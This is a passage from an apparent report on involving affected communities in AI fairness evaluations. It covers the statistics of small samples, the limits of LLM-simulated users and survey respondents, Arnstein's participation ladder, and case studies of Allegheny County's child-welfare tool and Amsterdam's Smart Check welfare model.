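People who agree on the problem may still want different tests. In the credit study with 26 participants, 21 chose gender as a feature to check, but they used seven different metrics. Luo and colleagues discuss several ways to combine such choices. A team could adopt the most popular choices, though this may repeat prejudices that most people share. It could ask participants to negotiate, which is slow and can end in deadlock. It could also look for a model that satisfies everyone as far as possible, but methods for this are at an early stage.

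Specialists also disagree, so disagreement among affected people is not a good reason to leave the decision to specialists. The equity experts in the medical study agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, and the fraud-detection team that Madaio and colleagues observed argued heatedly over its metric. In most cases, a team can learn more by reporting the groups separately and asking why they differ than by averaging them. If young accent speakers mind a recogniser's errors less, for example, asking why could show whether they rarely dictate or have given up expecting it to work.

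A related worry is that four students can't speak for all students. They can't, but an evaluator doesn't always need them to. Diego's question showed that the categories had a gap, and it would have shown this even if nobody else in the class ever guessed aloud. Suppose that one student in five would notice some other problem with the labels. The chance that at least one of four students mentions it is

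1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%,

and with 15 students it rises to 96%. Small groups are therefore useful for finding problems.

Interviews with a few people are much less useful for ruling problems out than for finding them. If none of four randomly chosen students reports a problem, up to about half the class could still have it, at the usual 95% confidence level. Four people also cannot consent on behalf of a community. A company that interviews four accent speakers may say that it learned of a fault from them, but it has no basis for saying that accent speakers approve of the product.

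### Whether the changed evaluation is better

People without technical training can choose a test that misses what they care about. Consider the wish to keep gender out of a credit model. Suppose the model never receives an applicant's gender and gives good ratings to 90% of full-time workers and 50% of part-time workers. If 40% of women and 10% of men work part-time, the share with a good rating is

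women: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%

men: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%.

The model complies with the rule but still rates women 12 points lower. It also passes the counterfactual fairness test, because changing the gender on an application can't affect a model that doesn't use it. Whether the gap is unfair depends partly on how often part-time workers repay, but a team that ran only these two tests wouldn't know the gap existed. One participant in the study of criteria asked why a lender needs to collect gender at all, but a lender would struggle to calculate the gap without it.

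Another participant proposed a criterion that would catch the problem. It required the model to give the same rating when someone changed an applicant's gender, and to give good ratings to equal shares of women and men. So people without training don't always propose weak tests.

A strict limit on the gap between groups can also fail a model that has no gap. Suppose a team tests a model on 60 women and 140 men, and the model's true rate of good ratings is 80% for both. The measured rates would differ by more than three percentage points about 63% of the time through chance alone, so a participant who rejected any gap above three points would usually fail the model. To reduce these false failures to 5%, the team would need about 1,400 women and 1,400 men.

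Participants in the study of criteria understood the definitions, averaging 89 out of 100 on a ten-question quiz. But someone can know what a metric means without knowing how it behaves in a small sample or when other features carry the same information. A sensible division of work is for affected people to say what should never happen and how much would be too much, and for a statistician to find a test that can detect it. The statistician then has to show them what the test would pass and fail, because it may miss their original concern. Specialists' judgments need checking too, since experts missed the claim about skin thickness.

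When consumers flag 50 answers and physicians flag four, the consumers may have found 46 harms that the physicians missed, or they may have raised dozens of false alarms. The number of complaints isn't enough to tell which. If a developer responds to false alarms by making the model refuse more medical questions, some patients will lose useful advice, so even a technically sound change may not be an improvement.

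Following people after the test would give better evidence. The rail operator's supplier could have one team design a fairness test alone and another design one with rejected applicants and experienced controllers. Both teams would test the same screening tool. The operator could then interview a random sample of applicants without looking at their rankings, have controllers assess them, and see which test had identified the groups whose good candidates the tool ranked too low. For student talk, researchers could check whether labels that include guessing predict later learning more accurately than the original labels. None of the four studies of raters and participants described here made such a comparison.

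Some people argue that affected communities should be involved even if such a trial found that involving them made the test no more accurate, because a person whom a lender can reject is owed a say in what counts as fair treatment. This argument doesn't depend on the fourth premise, but it requires more than an interview, because a company can learn everything an applicant knows and still give the applicant no say.

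## Colleagues, crowdworkers and simulated users as substitutes

A company that can't reach the people its system affects can use substitutes, such as colleagues from the affected group, crowdworkers, fictional personas, or language models instructed to play users. All of these can expose faults, but few of them are affected by the system's decisions, which limits what the company can conclude from a good result.

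### Colleagues

Employees who belong to a group can stand in for its other members, and several of the teams that Madaio and colleagues studied proposed collecting data from such employees. Employees already have a duty of confidentiality, so they can try a product that the company won't show to outsiders. For example, a colleague with a regional accent can dictate into an unreleased speech recogniser and report the same afternoon that it gets local place names wrong.

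A colleague who belongs to an affected group may not share its situation. If a company's own fraud detector blocks an employee's payment, the employee knows whom to message and has a salary to cover the rent. Employees may also soften their criticism of a manager's project.

Even so, a few unrepresentative people can be more informative than a language model. *Synthetic social data* (Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo, 2025) compared six language models with small random samples of respondents to a large survey in Argentina, China, the UK and the US, using 15 questions on economic views and wellbeing. One respondent's answer was closer to the population average than the models' answers in 47.5% of cases. The average answer of two respondents was closer in 60.8% of cases, and that of sixteen in more than 86%. Most narrow subgroups, such as people with the same schooling and social class, also came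 closer to the population average than the models. However, colleagues at a technology company could be more unusual than any of these subgroups, and the study covered opinions, not experiences with a product.

### Crowdworkers

Crowdworkers are people who do short paid tasks online. A team may use them to stand in for the general public or, after screening, for a particular group. A crowdworker paid to dictate a letter in their own accent is hardly a substitute, because the task directly tests whether the speech recogniser can transcribe that person's speech. Crowdworkers provide weaker evidence when they have to play a role. Someone pretending to return an air purifier has no money at stake and may give up sooner, or be more patient, than a real customer.

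Recruiting participants through a website needn't cost much if the site can reach the right people. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) paid participants $12 an hour in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. At that rate, forty people working for forty minutes each would cost $320 before the website's fees. The harder problem is that the website may have too few users from some groups. For the study of online shopping tasks in *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) wanted about forty people in each group but found only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or over. In Nigeria, they had to ask participants to recruit others. Samples recruited online also leave out people without internet access.

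A team that pays for human opinions may also receive some AI-generated ones without knowing it. Ivetta and colleagues cite research by Zhang in which about 34% of people used AI tools to help them answer survey questions.

Asking crowdworkers to imagine belonging to a group they aren't part of is worse. Wang and colleagues point to past research that used blindfolded sighted people in place of blind participants. Someone who has just put on a blindfold lacks the experience of a blind person who may have used a screen reader for twenty years. The blindfolded tester could report that a website is unusable when it works well, and miss the one unlabelled button that stops an experienced user.

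### Written personas

A persona is a short description of an invented user, with details such as a name, job and goals, that stands in for absent people during a design discussion. A fraud-detection team might write one about a woman who sends money home twice a month and has no savings, which could prompt someone to ask what happens to her while a payment is on hold. But a persona contains only what its author knew or guessed. If nobody on the team knows that senders must travel to a branch to prove their identity, the persona won't include that trip.

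Personas that start from a demographic label can easily become stereotypes. Wang and colleagues note that designers increasingly recommend describing behaviour instead. They also tested ways to get a wider range of answers from language models, for tasks such as brainstorming possible harms. Labels such as race and gender were never necessary to get the widest range. Random descriptions of people, with details such as a pet and a favourite meal, usually worked best.

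The problem remains when a language model writes the personas. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites research that found that the prompting method affected how stereotyped the portraits were, and that models often did worse with marginalised groups.

### Simulated shoppers and real ones

Unlike a persona, a simulated user can hold a conversation. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service systems, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat, or only the thermostat if the right keyboard is out of stock. A second model, the agent, can look up orders and change them under the shop's rules. Software then checks whether the shop's final records are correct and whether the agent gave the customer the required information.

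Seshadri and colleagues first ran all 115 retail tasks with different models playing the customer. The agent was always GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. It succeeded in 67.0% of tasks when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9% when the newer Sonnet 4.5 did. Only the simulated customer changed between the two runs, though the researchers warn that newer models may have seen the test during training.

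People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then took the place of the simulated customer, and each attempted four of 18 tasks. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
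| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The dialect gap remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. It was widest among people aged 55 or over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the second figure comes from the 22 people mentioned above. Differences between countries were not significant. Because race and dialect went together in the American sample, the results don't show how much of the gap came from the dialect itself.

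The calibration error measures how far simulated success rates are from real ones at each level of difficulty:

error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with humans on tasks at level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. Suppose there are two levels with equal weight.

| | Real users | Simulated users | Difference |
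|---|---|---|---|
| Harder tasks | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Easier tasks | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Average | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

The averages match, so a team that compared only the averages would find no error, but the calibration error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 points.

The researchers picked three tasks at each of six levels, from those where the agent never succeeded with a simulated user to those where it always did, so the simulated average was 50%. The agent's average success rate with real Standard American English speakers was almost exactly the same, even though the calibration error for them was 11.7 points. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the simulated average was about 11 points too high. The simulated user had no assigned dialect, so the simulation produced one success rate for everyone and could not have revealed the gap between the two groups.

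Some of the calibration error probably arises because the researchers set each task's level from only five simulated runs. An agent that normally completes a task 30% of the time has a 0.7⁵ = 17% chance of failing all five, which would put the task in the bottom level with a simulated rate of zero. Real users would then seem to do surprisingly well on it, even if the simulation were faithful. This could help explain why the agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks it had never completed in simulation. It doesn't explain the difference in success between dialects, which was measured using only human conversations.

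Simulated customers used words such as "please" and "sorry" in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for humans. When the researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind, they blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. Users caused 62.2% of the human failures, for example by misunderstanding something or doing only part of the task. But the participants were working from a script about someone else's order, and some of them may have misread it in a way that a real customer wouldn't, so these failures may not be a good reason for a company to design for confused customers.

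Changing the simulated customer's instructions reduced the calibration error for some groups and raised it for others. Telling the customer to be less polite reduced the error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but raised it by 2.4 for Standard American English speakers. Giving the customer a typical name and a home city from each country reduced the error by 7.9 points for India, raised it by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed it for Nigeria. A team without human data would not know which of these changes to keep.

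### Newer models

A larger comparison suggests that simulation can predict success rates well but reproduce the conversations poorly. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the United States attempt all 165 τ-bench tasks, which cover a shop and an airline. They compared these people with 31 simulators, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

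They used a similar calibration error but set each task's difficulty from the average of all the simulators, which reduces the effect of chance. Comparing different batches of people on the same tasks gave an error of 8.1 points, so no simulator could be expected to do much better. Claude Sonnet 3.7 matched that figure and GPT-4o came close at 9.6 points, but the newer GPT-5.1 had an error of 17.2 points.

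Zhou and colleagues also combined conversational style, reactions, success rates and ratings into a score out of 100. People compared with other people scored 92.7, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Claude Sonnet 3.7, though accurate on success rates, scored only 60.3. Simulators tended to supply every detail at once and rarely complained. In one example, a person gave a name and postcode as a sentence fragment and took eight turns to return an air purifier, while GPT-4o finished the same task in three polite turns. Such a simulator might help a team rank two agents, but it would be a poor guide to why customers give up.

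Attempts to make simulators more lifelike have had mixed results. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that Naous and colleagues trained models on the users' side of real conversations and found that assistants performed substantially worse with these simulated users. Zhou and colleagues tested four such specialised models, and all of them lowered the agent's success below its level with human users. This was apparently because the models followed the task poorly, rather than because they were realistic. One sometimes began by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. Asking GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually and show frustration made it less humanlike overall and raised its calibration error from 18 to 29 points.

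The software's success scores are also doubtful. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations it scored as failures had succeeded, and that a third of those it scored as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. Seshadri and colleagues used the same kind of automatic check to measure the dialect gap in their study. The gap shows that the agent more often left the records wrong or omitted required information for one group, but it doesn't measure how satisfied each group was.

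Zhou and colleagues did not compare simulators across demographic groups, so their encouraging calibration results apply only to their mostly English-speaking American sample as a whole. General progress in AI won't necessarily close the remaining gap, because more capable models were not reliably better at imitating users outside OpenAI's GPT series.

### Simulated survey answers

Some companies use simulated people only to answer questions. A team could ask a model to answer as a hundred rejected applicants and use the replies to decide which errors matter. This works much better for broad averages than for the differences between groups that a fairness evaluation is meant to find.

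*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, July 2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, against a survey of American attitudes and a survey of values in 63 countries. When the researchers asked for the probability of each answer, the models closely reproduced the overall spread of American answers. But none predicted individuals' answers better than a table listing the most common answer among real people with the same demographic profile. On the international survey, Sonnet got 23.6% of individual answers right when it had to choose one, compared with 38.8% for the table.

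The models also exaggerated how much a person's group determines their opinions. Chen and colleagues measured this with η² (eta squared), the share of all the variation in answers that lies between groups. An invented example shows how a survey can get the average right and the groups wrong:

| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Group A answering yes | 60% | 95% |
| Group B answering yes | 50% | 15% |
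| Average, if the groups are equal in size | 55% | 55% |
| η² | 1% | 65% |

Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks in the real survey answers, but up to 67% in the simulated ones. When Chen and colleagues used Sonnet's single answers to find which group held an opinion most strongly, they got the wrong group in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. A fairness team that relied on such answers could spend its budget on a disagreement that doesn't exist.

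SimBench, a collection of 20 datasets, covers a wider range of behaviour. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, scored 45 models on how closely they predicted the spread of a group's answers. A perfect prediction scores 100, and treating every answer as equally likely scores 0. In simplified form, if 70% of people say yes, a guess of 50% is 20 points out and scores 0. A prediction of 58% is 12 points out and scores

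100 × (1 − 12 ÷ 20) = 40.

The best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Models did better on opinion surveys than on choices, such as whether to take a gamble. On questions chosen because groups answer them differently, scores fell when models had to imitate a specific group instead of the whole population. They fell by an average of 1.2 points for groups defined by gender and 9.9 for groups defined by how religious people are.

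Larger models scored higher, so newer ones may have improved on these results. But Hu and colleagues also found that training models to follow instructions helped on questions where people mostly agree and hurt where they disagree most. Chen and colleagues found that more capable models exaggerated group differences at least as much as smaller ones.

### Flattened groups and caricatures

Simulations can exaggerate differences between groups while erasing differences within them. In the invented survey, four in ten members of group A disagreed with the majority, but only one in twenty did in the simulation. Wang and colleagues call this loss of variety within a group "flattening". They compared answers from 3,200 people across 16 identities with answers from four 2023 models, and the people's answers varied more on nearly every measure. Models asked to speak as non-binary people often described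 the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored, while one human participant used two sets of pronouns and found the matter complicated.

The models also tended to describe some groups as outsiders would. Wang and colleagues asked people to answer both as themselves and as members of groups they didn't belong to. On questions about identity and politics, the models' answers for people with impaired vision and non-binary people were often closer to outsiders' imitations than to what members wrote. For example, when asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it could not fully see "the images of crowds at the border". Using a name common among Black Americans instead of the label "Black" usually brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, but did not remove the difference.

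These models are old, but flattening has persisted. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a very large study in which simulated people varied less than real ones on 154 of 164 outcomes. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) tested eight more recent models, mostly small, and none matched the variety of a human sample. Some models produced characters who were too alike, while the models that followed their assigned characters most faithfully exaggerated the differences between characters.

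Models can also understate the gap between groups. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that groups whose real answers differed considerably often received very similar simulated ones. Its tasks included rating the appeal of websites, and models may have fewer stereotypes to draw on for that than for politics. Because the error can go in either direction, a team can't correct for it by shrinking or stretching every simulated gap.

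The same problem affects models that rate text on a group's behalf. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 models with real raters of online comments, emails and posts. Without demographic instructions, the models generally agreed best with White, college-educated raters. Real Black raters found comments slightly more offensive than average, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling instruction-trained models to answer as a Black rater raised their scores by 0.080, and their ratings were further from those of real Black raters than without the instruction. Real women's ratings of offensiveness were almost exactly average, but the instruction to answer as a woman still raised the models' scores by 0.039. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that such prompting should not replace recruiting raters from the group.

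### The case for substitutes, and what they can't replace

Simulation is useful partly because it is easy to repeat. Zhou and colleagues could run each of their 31 simulators through all 165 tasks, for more than 5,000 conversations, while their human study produced 495. A team that changes its agent every week can't recruit hundreds of people each time. Simulated users can also try rare combinations of requests that a small human sample would miss.

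Substitutes can also spare people distress. Wang and colleagues accept that a team may want a substitute when taking part would expose people to upsetting material. A charity building a chatbot for victims of exploitation could use simulated conversations to check that the chatbot never asks for a name and always shows the exit button. Survivors who later agreed to help wouldn't have to spend their time on faults the designers could have found. The same preparation would help an association whose members are tired of testing half-finished products.

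Even a perfectly accurate simulation would not give the people affected a say. A simulated applicant can object to a ranking, but the supplier can delete the objection, and no real applicant will know it existed. Real applicants might question whether the rail operator should use software to rank people at all, or ask for a promise and return a year later to check whether the operator kept it. Hu and colleagues warn that replacing participation with simulation can remove marginalised people's opportunities to shape decisions that affect them. Wang and colleagues argue that some of their concerns would remain even if the technical faults were fixed.

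If a team would otherwise have consulted nobody, running a simulation does not replace any consultation in that evaluation. Over time, though, cheap simulations can make it harder to justify a budget for meeting real people, especially if managers see a chart labelled "applicants' views" and assume that the company has already asked applicants.

### Uses the evidence permits

Substitutes are most reliable for finding faults that a team can then check. If they find no faults, that is much weaker evidence that the system has none. When a simulated customer asks for a red suitcase and the agent orders a blue one, the transcript proves the mistake, even if the customer sounded unnatural. The team can just as easily confirm a colleague's report that the recogniser drops the word "not".

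Simulated users can also help a team compare versions of a system, provided that the team checks the result with people. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks in each field and reporting whether the ranking holds. For a fairness evaluation, those people would have to include members of every group the team intends to compare, because simulation might rank two versions correctly for customers in general and still favour the one that works worse for speakers of a particular dialect.

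The evidence does not support using simulated people to estimate the size of a gap between groups, to rate how severe a harm is for a group, or to decide what error rate its members would accept. A small human sample is a better start for those purposes, but its estimates are imprecise. With forty people in each of two groups and four tasks per person, the measured difference in success rates would have a margin of error of at least 11 points. Such a sample could reveal a gap like the one between the oldest American participants, but it could easily miss a gap of five points.

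## Consultation, partnership and control

A company that replaces forty simulated customers with forty real ones gets better evidence, but the real customers may have no more influence over the product than the simulated ones did. They try it and answer questions, and the company decides what to do next. At the other extreme, the people a system affects could run the evaluation themselves and decide whether anyone may use it.

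### Ways to classify participation

The best-known scale of participation comes from city planning. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. The table applies these kinds to an invented case in which a company tests its fraud detector for fairness to the people whose payments it might block.

| Rung | Arnstein's group | What the company might do |
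|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Set up a panel of senders so that it can advertise having one |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Teach blocked senders to change their habits |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Publish its false-alarm rates, with no way to reply |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Survey senders and promise nothing |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Give a few senders seats on a committee whose advice it can ignore |
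| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Agree the pass mark jointly with a senders' association |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Let the association set the pass mark |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Pay for a test that the association runs and acts on |

Arnstein classed surveys as a form of "tokenism". She accepted that asking for opinions can be a legitimate step, but called it a sham if nothing else goes with it, because citizens then have no assurance that anyone will take their concerns into account.

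People can also contribute to an AI system without having any say in it. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane et al., 2020) distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) gives examples of each. Participation as work includes supplying training data, perhaps without consent or pay. A one-off focus group is participation as consultation. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship that benefits both sides, in which a community helps decide whether to build the model at all. A sender whose past payments trained the fraud detector has participated through work, probably without knowing it.

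Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) sort participation by its purpose in *Power to the People?*: to improve an algorithm's performance, to improve the process of designing it, or to let a community explore what it wants. Speakers with a regional accent who record sentences for a speech recogniser serve the first purpose. If they help to choose which groups the company compares, they serve the second. For the third, they could meet without any product in mind and discuss what, if anything, they want from speech technology. Birhane and colleagues want organisers to consider who ought to benefit most, since a company can co-opt participation for its own ends. The speakers who record sentences might get a much better recogniser but still have no say over it.

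### Who picks the harm, sets the threshold and stops the launch

Participants can have a lot of power over one decision in an evaluation and none over another. Three decisions matter most for the fraud detector.

| Decision | Consultation | Partnership | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harm to measure | Senders describe their problems and the company picks one | Both sides must agree | The senders' association picks |
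| How much harm is too much | The company asks what would be acceptable, then decides | Both sides must agree | The association sets the limit |
| Whether to launch | The company hears objections, then decides | Neither side can approve the launch alone | The association decides |

Control over the threshold does little good if someone else has chosen the wrong harm to measure. Suppose the company decides to count wrongly blocked payments and lets the association set the limit, and the association chooses 1%. The company then tests two versions of the detector.

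| Per 1,000 honest payments | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly blocked | 20 | 10 |
| Days until the company releases each one | 1 | 10 |
| Total days of waiting | 20 | 100 |

Version B passes and version A fails, although B keeps people waiting five times as long in total. If the senders had also chosen which harm to measure, they might have counted days of waiting. If the company can launch a version that fails, the senders' power over the first two decisions only lets them document the harm well.

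### How much participants usually decide

Researchers who call their projects participatory seldom give participants much power over any of these decisions. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) analysed 80 research articles about AI systems designed with participatory methods and interviewed 12 of the articles' authors.

| What participants did | Articles (of 80) |
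|---|---|
| Helped to shape the user interface | 80 |
| Took part more than once | 18 |
| Helped to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Gave input on the model, such as its features or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Stayed involved throughout the project | 3 |
| Could rule out using AI | 0 |

The zero results partly from how the researchers chose the articles. Each article had to describe the design of an AI system, so a project would probably not appear if a community had talked the team out of building the system. That doesn't explain the other low numbers. In 74 of the 80 projects, the leaders also chose the participants. Ordinary product teams, which don't claim to be participatory, probably give communities less say.

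Some interviewees thought they had no time for fuller participation. One imagined it as having people come to the office and make every decision, which would leave those participants no life of their own. Delgado and colleagues call this a straw man. People can have power over decisions without giving up much time. A sender who spends one afternoon reading test results and voting against a launch could have more power than one who spends months in workshops and decides nothing.

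The newest survey of the field, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), looks more encouraging. It covers 131 participatory AI projects. Communities led 39 of them, and only six were public consultations. Participants took part in defining the problem in 85 projects and in evaluation in 57, but in model development in only nine.

These numbers don't show that participation has deepened since 2023, because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions. Many of the 80 earlier articles might not have qualified. The catalogue also relies mainly on English and German web sources, and about half of its projects are in North America or Europe. It is useful to evaluators as a source of precedents, because it lists 57 projects that report letting affected people help with an evaluation.

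### The Allegheny child-welfare tool

Researchers can use public agencies' documents to check which concerns an organisation wrote down. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using a model that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when somebody calls its child-welfare hotline. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, examined eight documents about the tool, written between 2014 and 2024, as part of a study of three American public-sector systems.

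The county described community engagement as a priority and counted six meetings about the project. But the outside stakeholders named in its process evaluation were domain experts and intermediaries, such as caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents lists affected families as participants.

The record does include people's questions about whether the tool would collect or share new information about families, and the presenters' reply that it used only data the county already held. In 2019, Brown and colleagues had reported a more basic objection from research with affected families, that the county should not treat poverty as a sign that a child is at risk. Pandey and Saxena found no official document showing that the county had received, considered or rejected this objection.

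They explain such omissions with what they call the "legibility trap". An agency decides in advance which kinds of input it will record, and those categories include worries about data security but not objections to the whole idea. On this account, an agency can fail to record such an objection even if everyone involved is sincere.

The Allegheny documents fit a simpler explanation equally well, that the county didn't invite the people most likely to object. The eight documents include no minutes, so they can't show whether anyone raised poverty at a meeting and a note-taker left it out. Five of them are also older than the study by Brown and colleagues. The objection did reach at least one person close to the tool, because Vaithianathan, lead author of the 2017 report on its development, co-authored that study. The coding also depends on the judgement of Pandey and Saxena, who settled their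 disagreements by discussion and published no measure of how often they agreed.

Whatever caused the omission, it matters for a fairness evaluation. The county's 2024 evaluation measured accuracy and racial differences in how often a call leads to an investigation. Racial differences did need checking, since a study by Cheng and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children, which the county's workers reduced to 9%. But a comparison by race can miss what the families objected to. Suppose that 40% of the families in each racial group are poor, and that the county investigates half of the calls about poor families and a fifth of the rest. The rate in each group is

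0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32%.

The racial gap is zero, although the county investigates poor families two and a half times as often as other families. An evaluator who had heard the objection could find this disparity by comparing families by income. The families were also asking whether the county should hold poverty against them even if it predicts harm to children, and an evaluator cannot answer that by measuring error rates.

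### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted people who receive benefits and recorded their objection. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported this in a joint investigation, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to choose which welfare applications to send to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit applicants at home. Caseworkers made this choice at the time, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check would give each application a risk score based on 15 pieces of information, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and catch more errors.

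In late 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council objected that variables such as year of birth would make the model discriminate, that the city would process too much personal data to catch a few irregularities, and that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

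The argument about proportion rested on the council's figure that only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. Suppose a model screens 1,600 applications, 48 of them fraudulent, and catches 80% of the frauds while wrongly flagging 10% of everyone else. It would flag about 38 frauds and 155 honest applicants, so four out of five people it sent to investigators would have done nothing wrong. Smart Check was also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud, so its real results could have been better. Still, a comparison between groups doesn't address the council's question of whether the cases caught justified the intrusion.

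The city took the council's advice on details. It removed age and other variables that could introduce bias, and then it carried on.

### The metric, the pilot and the decision

The city also chose the definition of fairness. It wanted the share of applicants wrongly flagged to be the same in every group, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The figures for the first version of the model, from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, show how much depended on this choice.

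| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared about 30% worse on the city's measure. An applicant who filled in the form correctly might care more about the middle row, which gives the chance that the model will flag them anyway. Non-Dutch applicants fared 70% worse on that measure, while Dutch applicants fared worse on the one in the last row.

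The city reduced the bias against migrants by changing how much weight the model gave to different past cases. It then ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The model also led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

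The city's research platform gives a more favorable account, in which the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and the result on bias was inconclusive. The accounts of bias may be compatible. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the difference could easily be due to chance. If those rates were 30% and 36.6%, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But the two accounts also differ on whether the model performed better than caseworkers, and small numbers alone don't explain that.

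In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because of the pilot's results, and the city council agreed the following April. According to the Pulitzer Center article, he later said it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The benefit recipients had advised the city to stop 20 months earlier. They had influenced which data the model used, but the city chose the harm, the metric and the threshold, and an elected official made the decision to stop.

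The council's warning about discrimination seems justified in hindsight, even though some of the pilot's bias was against Dutch applicants. Its other two objections would have applied even if the model had treated every group equally. Stopping the project also had a drawback, because the city went back to relying on caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, replied that the council had always said the existing system discriminated.

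Amsterdam abolished its Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the arrangement wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). There is no evidence that Smart Check was the reason. The *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), the ordinance that created a successor, lets the city's executive appoint the members. The executive must take account of advice that arrives on time but still makes the decision, so the arrangement counts as placation on Arnstein's ladder.

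### Participation-washing

Sloane and colleagues warn against participation-washing, or passing off consultation as shared decision-making. Some of the practitioners described earlier avoided consulting people because they feared it, but even a small consultation is not participation-washing if the company describes it honestly.

One way to check for participation-washing is to compare what an organisation claims with what participants were able to decide. Allegheny County does badly on this test, since it claimed to have sought the community's input but its documents list no affected families as participants. Amsterdam does better, since its research platform reports that the Participation Council wanted the project stopped, although the platform also calls citizen participation "crucial" to the model's development. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for Smart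 Check, lists the advantages the city expected, including more equal treatment of different groups, and marks the model as out of use, but it doesn't mention the council's objection or the bias found in the pilot.

Sloane and colleagues propose a shared database of failed participation projects so that others can learn from them. Smart Check is a good candidate because Amsterdam gave journalists versions of the model and ran their tests on data it couldn't legally share. Few companies would be as open about a project that had embarrassed them.

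### The demand to be able to refuse

Some critics want people to have a right to refuse a system altogether. Evaluators usually ask how to make a system fairer, which gives people who think it shouldn't exist no way to say so. Amnesty International and some Dutch welfare recipients argue that governments should not use AI at all for decisions such as who gets benefits. Testing may not reassure them, because people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened, as the researcher Hilde Weerts points out in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*. Safeguards don't necessarily win people over either. In a study of benefit recipients' views, described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, the prospect of a right of appeal raised trust in AI slightly but did not change recipients' basic rejection of it.

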